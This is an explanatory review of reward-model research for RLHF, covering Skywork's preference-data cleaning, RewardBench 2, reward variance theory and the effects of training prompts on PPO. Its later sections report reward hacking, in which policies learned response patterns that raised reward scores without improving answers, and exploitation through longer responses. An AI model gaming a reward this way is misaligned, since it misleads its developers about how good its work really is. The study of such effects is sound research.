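4. Find weak spots. For every gold pair that the reward model orders wrongly, the pipeline fetches eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. If the model orders the pair correctly with probability $p$, the pipeline fetches $8(1-p)$, rounded up. A probability of 0.7 therefore brings in three new pairs, and 0.9 brings in one.
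5. Label the new pairs. Several language models judge each one after reading similar gold examples. Each model votes more than once, and the pipeline combines the votes across models. The new pairs join the silver set, and the next round begins.

The second stage processes the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people. If the first-stage reward model's choice matches a pair's existing label, the pair stays as it is. Otherwise, language models label it, as in step 5. The team also trains another reward model on the gold pairs alone, and admits pairs whose original label matches both this model's choice and the choice of either the language models or the first-stage reward model. This added about 5 million pairs without any new labelling.

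After cleaning, 26 million pairs remained. Liu's group used them to train seven reward models of 0.6B to 8B parameters, all with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. For an eighth, experimental model, they added pairs from the discarded 14 million after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs.

A reward model that filters its own training data could entrench its own mistakes. To check for this, the team asked people to judge random samples of the labels. People agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had flipped. When the company's older 8B reward model did the filtering, they agreed with 69% of the kept labels and 57% of the flipped ones.

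### Which part of the cleaning mattered

Tests on an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, measured the effects of quantity and quality separately. Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs to the starting set did not improve the reward model. With cleaned pairs, the score kept rising as the dataset grew, and it rose most in the second stage, which added the most pairs. Swapping the labels of pairs rejected during cleaning and adding them back raised the score further at every step, so those pairs evidently contained usable information but had the wrong labels.

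Liu and colleagues then examined a single round of the first stage. Filtering the pairs with language models that saw no human examples raised the reward model's average by 0.1 points over the starting model, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar gold pairs raised the average 0.9 points above the result of their unaided filtering, so human judgements helped even when a language model did the labelling.

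Human labels were only useful under certain conditions, though. In another test, the same annotators worked in three different ways, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Reward model average |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also the description of the pair from step 1 | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 |

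The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the first gain could easily be due to chance. Having people simply read two responses and pick one added little. Much of the older human preference data was collected this way, which might partly explain why human datasets did poorly in the 2024 comparison.

The dataset took a modest amount of human work for its size. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, roughly 100,000 in all. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 each, the annotations cost about $10,000 to $70,000, excluding the cost of running the language models.

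In the early version, about 290,000 cleaned pairs, far fewer than 26 million, were enough to train an 8B reward model that outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters. The final 8B model averages 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for that 70B model.

The data also made the reward model less likely to prefer a response for its style. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the worse response is better presented. Skywork's previous 8B model chose the better response in 49.3% of these pairs, the older 70B model in 54.0%, and the new 8B model in 86.5%. Nvidia's 7B reward model, which encouraged longer and longer responses, might therefore have done better with different data. A larger model still helps when the data stay the same. Among Qwen3 models trained on Skywork's cleaned pairs, accuracy on the hard set rises from 54.8% at 0.6B to 70.1% at 8B.

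### Data against size on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* measures the effects of both changes on one scale. Except in the "ties" category, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. In "ties", several answers are equally right, and the model should score them all above the wrong ones without strongly favouring any. The table shows the results when Skywork switched its 8B Llama model to the new data, and when the benchmark's developers moved from an 8B to a 70B Llama model without changing the data.

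| Category | Prompts | Skywork 8B, old to new data | Developers' model, 8B to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 69.9 → 84.6 | 74.3 → 81.3 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 42.5 → 66.3 | 44.4 → 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 62.8 → 77.6 | 61.7 → 69.9 |
| Safety | 450 | 93.3 → 96.7 | 89.6 → 88.4 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | 96.2 → 98.4 | 90.7 → 86.5 |
| Ties | 102 | 74.1 → 81.2 | 76.4 → 88.3 |
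| Average | 1,865 | 73.1 → 84.1 | 72.8 → 76.1 |

The new data added 11.0 points, and the larger model added 3.3. The new data improved scores in every category, while the larger model raised three and lowered three. However, its 2.5-point loss on precise instructions is a difference of only four prompts.

The comparison between data and size is uneven. Skywork's dataset grew about 325-fold, from about 80,000 pairs to 26 million, and the labelling changed too. The developers made their model about nine times larger and trained both sizes on the same 350,000 or so pairs. They also did most of their tuning on 8B models and ran only the best settings at 70B, which may understate the benefit of size. Skywork probably used far more computation for its improvement. But a team pays for training data once, while a larger reward model costs more every time it scores a response.

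In their other runs, the developers changed data and model size separately within one family of models, which makes the comparison cleaner. Each score is the best of the runs with that combination of data and size.

| Starting model | Tülu 3 pairs (270,000) | Skywork's older pairs (80,000) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B SFT | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |

Adding Skywork's 80,000 pairs to the Tülu 3 data raised the score by 4.7 points at 8B and by 6.0 at 70B. Going from 8B to 70B raised it by 2.7 points on the Tülu 3 data and by 4.0 on the combined data. The 8B model with the extra pairs therefore outscored the 70B model without them. The gains from data and model size added up here, unlike in the 2024 study, where the mixture did not improve the 70B model's RewardBench score. This difference may be because Skywork selected its pairs carefully, while the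 2024 mixture had no comparable filter.

Quantity also matters, since scores fell when the developers trained on only part of either dataset. But the smaller dataset beat the larger one by 3.2 points, mainly because it was much better for safety and focus. The Tülu 3 data were better for factuality, by 74.3 to 62.9. Combining the datasets kept most of both advantages and raised the average score, but the higher average hides a drop in the 8B model's mathematics score to 57.9, below its score with either dataset alone. With 183 prompts, this drop could be chance.

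### The model underneath

A reward model also inherits abilities from the language model it is trained from. In the same experiments, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on mathematics after training on either the Skywork pairs or both datasets. That is 9.9 points above the 8B Llama model trained on both datasets, and slightly above the 70B Llama model's 69.9. The Qwen language models are also strong at mathematics. The lead over the 70B model is only about three prompts and depends on the training data, since the Qwen model trained on Tülu 3 pairs alone scored 64.5. Even so, switching from the 8B Llama model to Qwen raised the mathematics score as much as switching to the 70B Llama model, which is nearly nine times larger.

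The starting model's earlier training matters too. The developers trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B as reward models on both datasets. The base model averaged 64.9, the Tülu 3 SFT version 68.2 and Meta's Instruct version 72.8. This 7.9-point spread is more than twice the gain from moving from 8B to 70B.

In Skywork's results, the choice of starting model evidently still matters with far more data. After training on the same 26 million pairs, the 8B Llama model averaged 85.8 over the seven benchmarks and the 8B Qwen3 model averaged 79.3.

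### A small dataset and a very large one

Wang's team at Nvidia trained the reward models for Nemotron-Cascade on 82,000 preference pairs. The team also tested whether WorldPM, a reward model pre-trained on 15 million preference pairs, would make a better starting point. A 72B reward model that started from WorldPM scored 94.1 on RewardBench, while one that started from Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct scored 95.2.

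The difference is only about 30 of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, so it doesn't prove that the 15 million pairs did harm, but it does suggest that they added little. RewardBench may not be the best test of their benefit, though, because a model that scores 95 has almost no room to improve. Liu's group also found that once RewardBench scores pass about 80, further gains often don't appear on other benchmarks.

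According to Liu and colleagues, the WorldPM researchers found that more data steadily improved judgements about objective matters but not about subjective ones. Skywork's results only partly fit this. The cleaned data raised the 8B model's accuracy on pairs with a verifiably correct answer to 83.4, from its predecessor's 62.5, but they also raised agreement with Chatbot Arena votes from 62.2 to 77.3. Skywork's data sources probably included votes from that site, which would raise the second score, although the team removed training pairs that overlapped with benchmark prompts.

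### How fast the gain from more comparisons shrinks

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which three MIT researchers published in September 2026, gives a formula for how much a given number of comparisons can achieve. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a bell curve, and a policy tries to pick good responses using the comparisons it has seen. The improvement can't exceed

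$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$\Delta$ is the rise in average true reward over the starting policy, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward among responses. $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $K$ is the KL budget, which limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. $p$ is the share of responses that would be relevant to a given prompt, and it represents how well comparisons made on one prompt carry over to another.

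The bound is the lower of two limits. First, a policy with KL budget $K$ can't raise its average reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information is. Second, $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the data provide no useful information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of those $2pM$ responses, which is only about $\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ standard deviations above the mean if rewards are normally distributed.

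Suppose $\sigma$ is 1, $p$ is 0.01 and $K$ is 8. With 10,000 comparisons, the amount of data limits the improvement to 3.26. With 100,000, the limit is 3.90, so ten times the data raises it by 20%. With a million, the KL budget limits the improvement to 4.0, and more data would help only if the policy could move further from its starting point. The researchers also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the bound.

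To test the formula, they took the 70B reward model's scores as the true rewards and trained the three smaller reward models (0.6B to 4B) on its comparisons of responses from Qwen3 4B Instruct. They increased the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt, which raised $M$ from 600 to 300,000. They then applied each reward model to 128 new prompts with 8,192 sampled responses each, ran best-of-N for many values of N, and recorded the highest true reward reached.

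The peak was nearly linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97–99% of the variation at all three sizes, while a line in $M$ explained at most 57%. The fits with $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ did not differ significantly for the 0.6B model, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better for the two larger models. Either way, returns shrink quickly. If the fitted line continued beyond the range tested, going from 300,000 to about 15 million comparisons would bring half the gain of going from 600 to 300,000.

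The same curve fitted slightly less well when the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels. That is a milder effect than Skywork saw with its uncleaned pairs, which stopped helping altogether. But the noise in the MIT experiment was random, and all the labels came from a single judge. Public datasets combine labels from judges with different standards, whose errors may not average out as the data grow.

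Besides best-of-N, the researchers reweighted the sampled responses according to their reward, which approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. They left training a policy and using human preferences to future work. They also used the true reward to find the best value of N, whereas a team with only an imperfect reward model would have to guess when to stop increasing N.

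## Why a more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy

A reward model can be much better at picking good responses and still train a policy that is hardly better. In the 2024 study, Ivison and colleagues used the same reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO. Best-of-16 raised the SFT model's average by 5.8 points with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model and by 10.3 with the 70B one. After PPO, the two policies' averages were only 0.6 points apart. The two reward models trained on the data mixture also beat the 13B UltraFeedback model at best-of-16 but produced worse policies.

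The best-of-16 average covers only the benchmarks with long written answers, while the PPO average covers all 11, but this explains only a little of the gap. If factuality is excluded, because its only benchmark is multiple-choice, the difference between the two PPO policies grows from 0.6 to about 0.8.

Best-of-16 and PPO also use the reward model differently. In best-of-16, the reward model scores 16 responses to the user's prompt. PPO uses it only during training, so the policy then has to answer the user's prompt using what it learned from other prompts. PPO also changes the responses that the reward model has to score as training proceeds, whereas best-of-16 always draws them from the same SFT model.

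### 113 reward models and 17 PPO runs

*RewardBench 2* examined this gap with many more reward models. In its best-of-16 test, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses from Tülu 3 8B SFT to each prompt from seven benchmarks, including GSM8k, MATH, IFEval and AlpacaEval 2. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with its best-of-16 average. Scores on the factuality questions were the best predictor, and scores on the mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

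The correlation of 0.87 is probably higher because a fairly weak model wrote the responses. The developers also tried stronger models, but so many of their 16 responses were correct that the reward model's choice mattered less. The correlation may therefore not hold for a model that already does well on these benchmarks.

PPO takes far more compute to test, so the developers ran it with only 17 reward models. Every run started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averages 54.1 on the nine benchmarks they used, and used prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data. DPO on the same preference data gives an average of 60.3.

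| Reward model built on | Preference data | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3, some with Skywork added | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3, some with Skywork added | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3, made poor on purpose | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

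In the first row, the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 span 18.7 points, but after PPO the policies' scores span only 1.2 points, and all nine are close to the DPO model's. The best policy, at 60.7, was trained with a reward model that scored 55.5, the second-lowest score in the row. RewardBench 2 scores identified the bad reward models in the last row, which the developers had made by training on flipped preferences, but did not distinguish a decent reward model from a very good one for training a policy.

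The PPO averages also somewhat overstate typical performance. For each reward model, the developers report the best intermediate policy checkpoint across several training settings, so the table doesn't show how often a run went wrong or how early it had to stop.

### Lineage and prompts

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but the policies trained with them averaged 3 to 6 points less than those in the first row. One policy finished 0.4 points above its starting point. The developers repeated the training with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy.

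The lineages compared here are closely related, since Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. All 17 reward models also share the policy's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because PPO is harder to implement when the tokenizers differ. The evidence for the lineage effect comes from three reward models built on a single alternative starting model. A reward model from an entirely different family could do better or worse.

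The results don't show why lineage matters. In best-of-16, the Llama-based reward models were better than any of the others at choosing among responses from the same Tülu model that PPO started from, so the explanation can't be that they misjudge Tülu's responses. The cause must be something that best-of-16 doesn't test, such as how far apart the scores are or how the reward model handles the responses that the policy generates later in training.

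In a separate experiment, the developers had reward models score eight models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, a little higher than other reward models did. A Llama-based reward model might therefore make a Tülu policy's responses more like Llama's, although nobody has shown that this causes the poor PPO results.

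The two reward models trained only on Skywork's older pairs had the right lineage, but their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Their policies averaged 57.0 and 58.5. The developers attribute the drop to this mismatch, and that explanation fits what Ivison's group found when the policy was trained on unfamiliar prompts. But these two reward models also scored below average at best-of-16, which doesn't use PPO's prompts, so the Skywork pairs may simply have taught them less about the tasks in the test. However, the reward model with the lowest best-of-16 result in the first row, 48.0, still produced a policy that scored 60.2.

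The developers advise teams choosing a reward model to apply the recipe behind the top leaderboard model to their own starting model rather than download the top model itself, though downloading it is fine for best-of-N.

### Order and spread

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, so the size of the difference between two scores doesn't affect it. PPO, GRPO and other policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy in proportion to the rewards of its sampled responses, do depend on that size. The relevant quantity is the reward variance. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ and a prompt $x$, it is

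$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt. The variance is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. It depends on the policy as much as on the reward model, so a benchmark with a fixed set of responses can't measure it.

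Suppose a policy gives four responses to a prompt, A to D, each with probability 25%, and two reward models score them. The "flat" model ranks them correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The "spread" model separates the scores more but wrongly ranks B above A.

| | True quality | Flat reward model | Spread reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| Response B | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
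| Response C | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Response D | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.0 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 0.000125 | 0.135 |

With best-of-4, the flat reward model is better because it picks A, while the spread one picks B. For best-of-N in general, Razin's group proves that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one.

Policy-gradient training gives a different result. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has one adjustable number, its logit $\theta_y$, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient for that number is

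$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}[r_\phi]=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big(r_\phi(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)$$

For response A, this is 0.25 × 0.015, or about 0.004, with the flat reward model and 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075, with the spread one. Across all four responses, a small update with the spread reward model improves average true quality about 31 times as much as the same update with the flat one.

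Without a KL penalty, the spread reward model's mistake eventually leads the policy to B, which has a true quality of 0.7, while the flat reward model would lead it to A, which has 0.9. But a team stops training long before the policy gets there, and a KL penalty changes the end point too. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the best possible policy under the flat reward model writes A only 33% of the time and has an average quality of 0.57, compared with 0.72 under the spread reward model.

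Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training for any language model that picks its tokens in the usual way. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The hard part of the proof is showing that the gradient, which starts small, can't grow quickly during training.

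They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that misranks almost every pair of responses can be fast. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others, so the policy quickly learns to write it, and the order of the rest hardly matters. This second proof assumes that the policy has one adjustable number per response, and both proofs assume exact gradients, which real training can only estimate from samples.

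### Testing the theory on Pythia and Llama

To test this on language models, Razin's group fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, each with a different mix of pairs from UltraFeedback and pairs of the starting policy's own responses. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM itself with its scores squeezed together but in the same order. The group put all the reward models on the same scale, so low variance means that the policy's responses to a prompt get similar scores, not that the reward model uses small numbers.

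| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

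They then trained the policy with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response's score with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The flattened ArmoRM raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), even the original ArmoRM was slower than one of the reward models trained to imitate it. The imitations lost this advantage with longer training because the true reward they produced levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

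After one epoch, the rise in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, and the flattened one, which was built to be accurate and slow, lowers the correlations for accuracy. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with progress. They also found that policies trained with accurate reward models tend to reach a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

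A benchmark made of other models' responses can also rank the wrong reward model first. In the accuracy columns, the only one of the five trained reward models that never saw the policy's own responses is the most accurate on UltraFeedback responses and the least accurate on the policy's. Reward models with this profile were poor training signals for the policy and tended to cause overoptimization.

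In another experiment, the group trained policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Different policies gained the most true reward from different reward models. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. The scores it gave the policies rose quickly during training, but their true reward didn't rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate, so high variance doesn't help without accuracy either.

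Reward variance could plausibly explain the weak PPO results in the 2024 study and the lineage effect in *RewardBench 2*. This is still a guess, because nobody seems to have measured how much those reward models' scores vary across the policy's responses.

### Does GRPO remove the problem?

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which should cancel out a lack of spread, and in the example with four responses it does. The flat reward model's advantages become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the spread-out model's become 0.82, 1.09, −0.54 and −1.36. The flat model now improves true quality about 5% faster, as expected, since it ranks the responses perfectly.

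The example leaves out some complications of real training. When the differences between scores are tiny, a gradient estimated from a few sampled responses may be mostly noise, and scaling up the scores scales up the noise too. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying the rewards by a constant didn't change the trends, possibly in part because Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, already adjusts its steps to the size of recent gradients. Multiplying by a constant is also not quite what GRPO does, since GRPO uses a different factor for each prompt.

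Normalisation can't help when every response in a group gets the same score, which happens often if good responses are rare. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to one response in a hundred and 0 to the rest, so the variance is about 0.01. A group of eight responses has only about an 8% chance of containing a good one. In the other 92% of groups, every response scores 0, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

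Razin's group repeated its comparison of public reward models using GRPO, and reports that the theory's implications also hold there in practice. The direct test would be to train a policy with GRPO on a reward model that ranks responses perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores, and there seems to be no published run of this yet. GRPO seems to remove the part of the problem caused by the scale of the scores, but not the parts caused by noise and rarity. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores, so it lacks that benefit.

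### The "accuracy paradox"

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that policies do best with moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, all below 1 billion parameters, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models judged whether the answers were relevant, factual and complete. They saved each reward model at many points in its training, which gave accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness, and then ran PPO with the saved versions. For all three criteria and all three model sizes, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model.

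The explanation from Chen's group is that a very accurate reward model leads to overfitting, but their experiments don't test this directly. For relevance, the reward model that produced the best policy gave higher and more varied rewards than the most accurate one. For factuality, its rewards were higher but less varied, and for completeness they were lower but more varied. The relevance and completeness results would fit the idea that variation in rewards matters, but Chen's group measured how rewards varied over a training run, while Razin's theory concerns how they vary between responses to one prompt.

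There are three reasons not to rely on the paradox. The judges that evaluated the finished policies were also reward models, with accuracies of 70% for relevance, 78% for factuality and 71% for completeness, barely more accurate than the best ones used in training. Accuracy also varied with how long the reward model was trained, so either could explain the result. Finally, Chen's group looked for the best result among many combinations of reward model and training length. Most of those combinations used a reward model from the middle of the range, so the best result would often fall there by chance.

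Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of language models and one type of reward model, and they call for tests on larger models such as Llama 2. Later results at larger scale support a weaker version of their claim. In *RewardBench 2*, reward models that shared the policy's lineage produced about equally good policies across a wide range of accuracy, with no sign that moderate accuracy was best, and very inaccurate ones produced worse policies. Raychev's group found that a 4B story judge produced a worse policy as it became more accurate, but that was a single judge. A team has good reason to doubt that extra accuracy will improve its policy, but no good reason to make its reward model less accurate on purpose.

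### Newer tests of reward-model benchmarks

Work from late 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is a weak guide to the quality of the policy it trains. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a higher ArenaHard score, and that it mattered more how easily the reward model could be exploited, for example by writing longer responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, concludes that accuracy on held-out pairs can't guarantee a good policy, because training changes the responses that the reward model has to score.

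*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad, but the paper's theory implies that some errors do no harm to policy-gradient training and some even help. In the four-response example, a policy that prefers B to A loses at most 0.2 in true quality, while one that prefers D to A could lose 0.8. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the weighted versions usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

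The problem also occurs with generative reward models, not only with those that return a number. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3 14B and RRM-32B, that perform about equally well on three reward-model benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Each provided the reward for training a Qwen3 8B policy under the same conditions. The policy trained with Qwen3 14B kept improving, but the other policy's average score across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed. Qwen3 14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, which may have affected the result here too. The reward rose steadily in both runs, and only the regular tests on other benchmarks showed that one policy was getting worse.

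## Adding or changing the training prompts

PPO can train on thousands of mathematics questions that have no responses to compare, because the policy writes the responses and the reward model scores them. DPO in its basic form can't use these questions, because its loss needs a labelled pair of responses for each one. Pan and colleagues point out that DPO also has no explicit signal to promote good responses that are missing from its comparisons.

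Iterative and online versions of DPO avoid this limit, but *Just Say What You Want* (2024) notes that many of them need an extra reward model or a strong language model such as GPT-4 to label the policy's new responses. A team can therefore add unlabelled prompts easily only if it already has a model it can trust to judge the responses.

### Mathematics questions with four reward models

Earlier work with PPO mostly reused the reward model's training prompts or drew on a general pool of user questions. Ivison and colleagues tested whether choosing prompts for the GSM8k benchmark would help. They used each of their four reward models to train Tülu 2 13B on each of three prompt sets: questions from GSM8k's own training set, mathematics prompts from other sources, and 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts.

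To find the mathematics prompts, the researchers used Tülu 2 70B to tag prompts by type of task. These prompts came from UltraFeedback and two large collections of real chatbot conversations. The researchers kept prompts with the mathematics tag and few other tags, removed unclear and multilingual ones, and checked a small sample by hand.

With the GSM8k training questions, both 70B reward models produced large gains, and the best policy reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. The 13B reward model trained only on UltraFeedback did worse with both mathematics sets than with UltraFeedback prompts. The 13B mixture model and the 70B UltraFeedback model also did poorly with the mathematics prompts from other sources. Ivison's group suggests that weaker reward models generalise poorly to prompts unlike those they were trained on.

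The choice of prompts accounts for only part of the 16-point gain. With the full set of UltraFeedback prompts and a 70B reward model, the policy had already reached 58%, and the remaining 4 points could be chance. Every GSM8k score in the study is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that the team tested on 200 questions, not all 1,300 or so. Each score would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The rise from 46% to 62% is still convincing, but the 5-point gain from a larger reward model and the 6.5-point loss from the data mixture become much less certain.

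### A broader mixture

To improve the model more generally, the team added 20,000 math prompts and 20,000 code prompts to UltraFeedback, then randomly sampled 60,908 prompts from the combined pool to match UltraFeedback's size. Each cell below gives the score with UltraFeedback prompts, then the score with the mixed prompts.

| Reward model | GSM8k | Coding | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 → 54.5 | 47.7 → 47.8 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
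| 13B, mixture | 51.0 → 50.5 | 46.8 → 43.8 | 61.6 → 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 → 56.5 | 47.3 → 48.4 | 62.8 → 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 51.5 → 52.0 | 46.1 → 44.9 | 61.8 → 61.1 |

The average fell with all four reward models, although each drop alone is small enough to be noise. Neither GSM8k nor coding improved consistently. With the best reward model, coding gained 1.1 points, while instruction following lost 1.8 and truthfulness 1.3.

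Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already diverse enough and that shifting the balance away from other tasks slightly lowered the average. Their explanation can't fully account for the result, because they also trained on all the new prompts plus all of UltraFeedback and saw no further improvement.

The coding scores suggest that the reward models were part of the problem. Coding rose slightly with both UltraFeedback reward models and fell with both mixture reward models, by 3.0 points at 13B and 1.2 at 70B. The mixture reward models were probably trained on more coding questions, but many of those came from the noisy StackExchange pairs. Training on many prompts of one type may not be enough for a reward model to score the responses accurately.

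### The collapse on Llama 3

The same change did far more damage on Llama 3 8B, again with a 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

| Category | SFT model | PPO, UltraFeedback prompts | PPO, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.0 | 58.5 | 58.3 |
| Reasoning | 58.6 | 60.8 | 40.6 |
| Coding | 56.4 | 55.0 | 48.2 |
| Truthfulness | 59.2 | 72.8 | 62.4 |
| Safety | 92.8 | 91.8 | 91.0 |
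| Instruction following | 42.6 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| Overall average | 61.3 | 65.8 | 58.9 |

With mixed prompts, the Llama 3 average fell by 6.9 points, compared with 0.4 in the matching Llama 2 run, and ended below the SFT model's. Ivison and colleagues don't explain this drop. They write only that the Llama 3 results show similar trends, including no improvement from mixed prompts.

Reasoning accounts for about half of the drop. GSM8k and Big Bench Hard must have lost about 40 points between them. Scoring on both benchmarks depends on the answer appearing in a particular place in the response, so a policy that started formatting its answers differently could lose many points without reasoning any worse. A formatting change wouldn't easily explain the losses in coding and truthfulness, though.

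Training may also have become unstable. The team used the same settings as for Llama 2, and some of its other PPO runs had collapsed after more than one pass through the prompts. Without a repeat of the Llama 3 run, there is no way to tell whether the prompts themselves caused the collapse.

### Six million prompts at ByteDance

A much larger attempt to add prompts also failed at first. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with a million prompts and collected five million more, mainly for mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing. PPO on all six million averaged 37.7 on ByteDance's internal tests, the same as PPO on the original million. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

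Much of the reward came from a generative reward model that compared the policy's response with a reference response. It returned a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For tasks such as creative writing, an ordinary reward model picked the best of several responses from the SFT model as the reference. Programs checked responses to some other tasks directly, for example by running code.

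Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which should mean they were better than the reference. But Shen's group read the responses and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse. They contained patterns that raised the score without improving the answer, which is known as reward hacking. The higher the score, the more common and severe the hacking was.

Shen and colleagues therefore developed Pre-PPO, a method that selects the prompts with the lowest scores. It first normalises the scores within each type of task, since mathematics and creative writing have different score distributions. It then adds the bottom 10% of the new prompts, about half a million, to the original million. The team also changed the order of training, starting with code, then adding mathematics and finally everything else.

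| Test | Model size | PPO on the original prompts | Pre-PPO and new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests, first version | About 25B | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| Internal tests, first version | About 150B | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| Internal tests, harder version | About 25B | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| Internal tests, harder version | About 150B | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Human evaluation | About 150B | 64.4 | 67.6 |

On the harder tests, Pre-PPO alone raised the larger model's score from 34.0 to 35.1, and the new order added only another 0.3 points. With both changes, science and mathematics improved by 3.9 points on these tests, while instruction following improved by just 0.1.

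Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results worse. Shen's group concludes that good prompts are scarce. The way Pre-PPO works suggests, more specifically, that the results got worse because keeping a larger share adds prompts with higher scores, which had more reward hacking.

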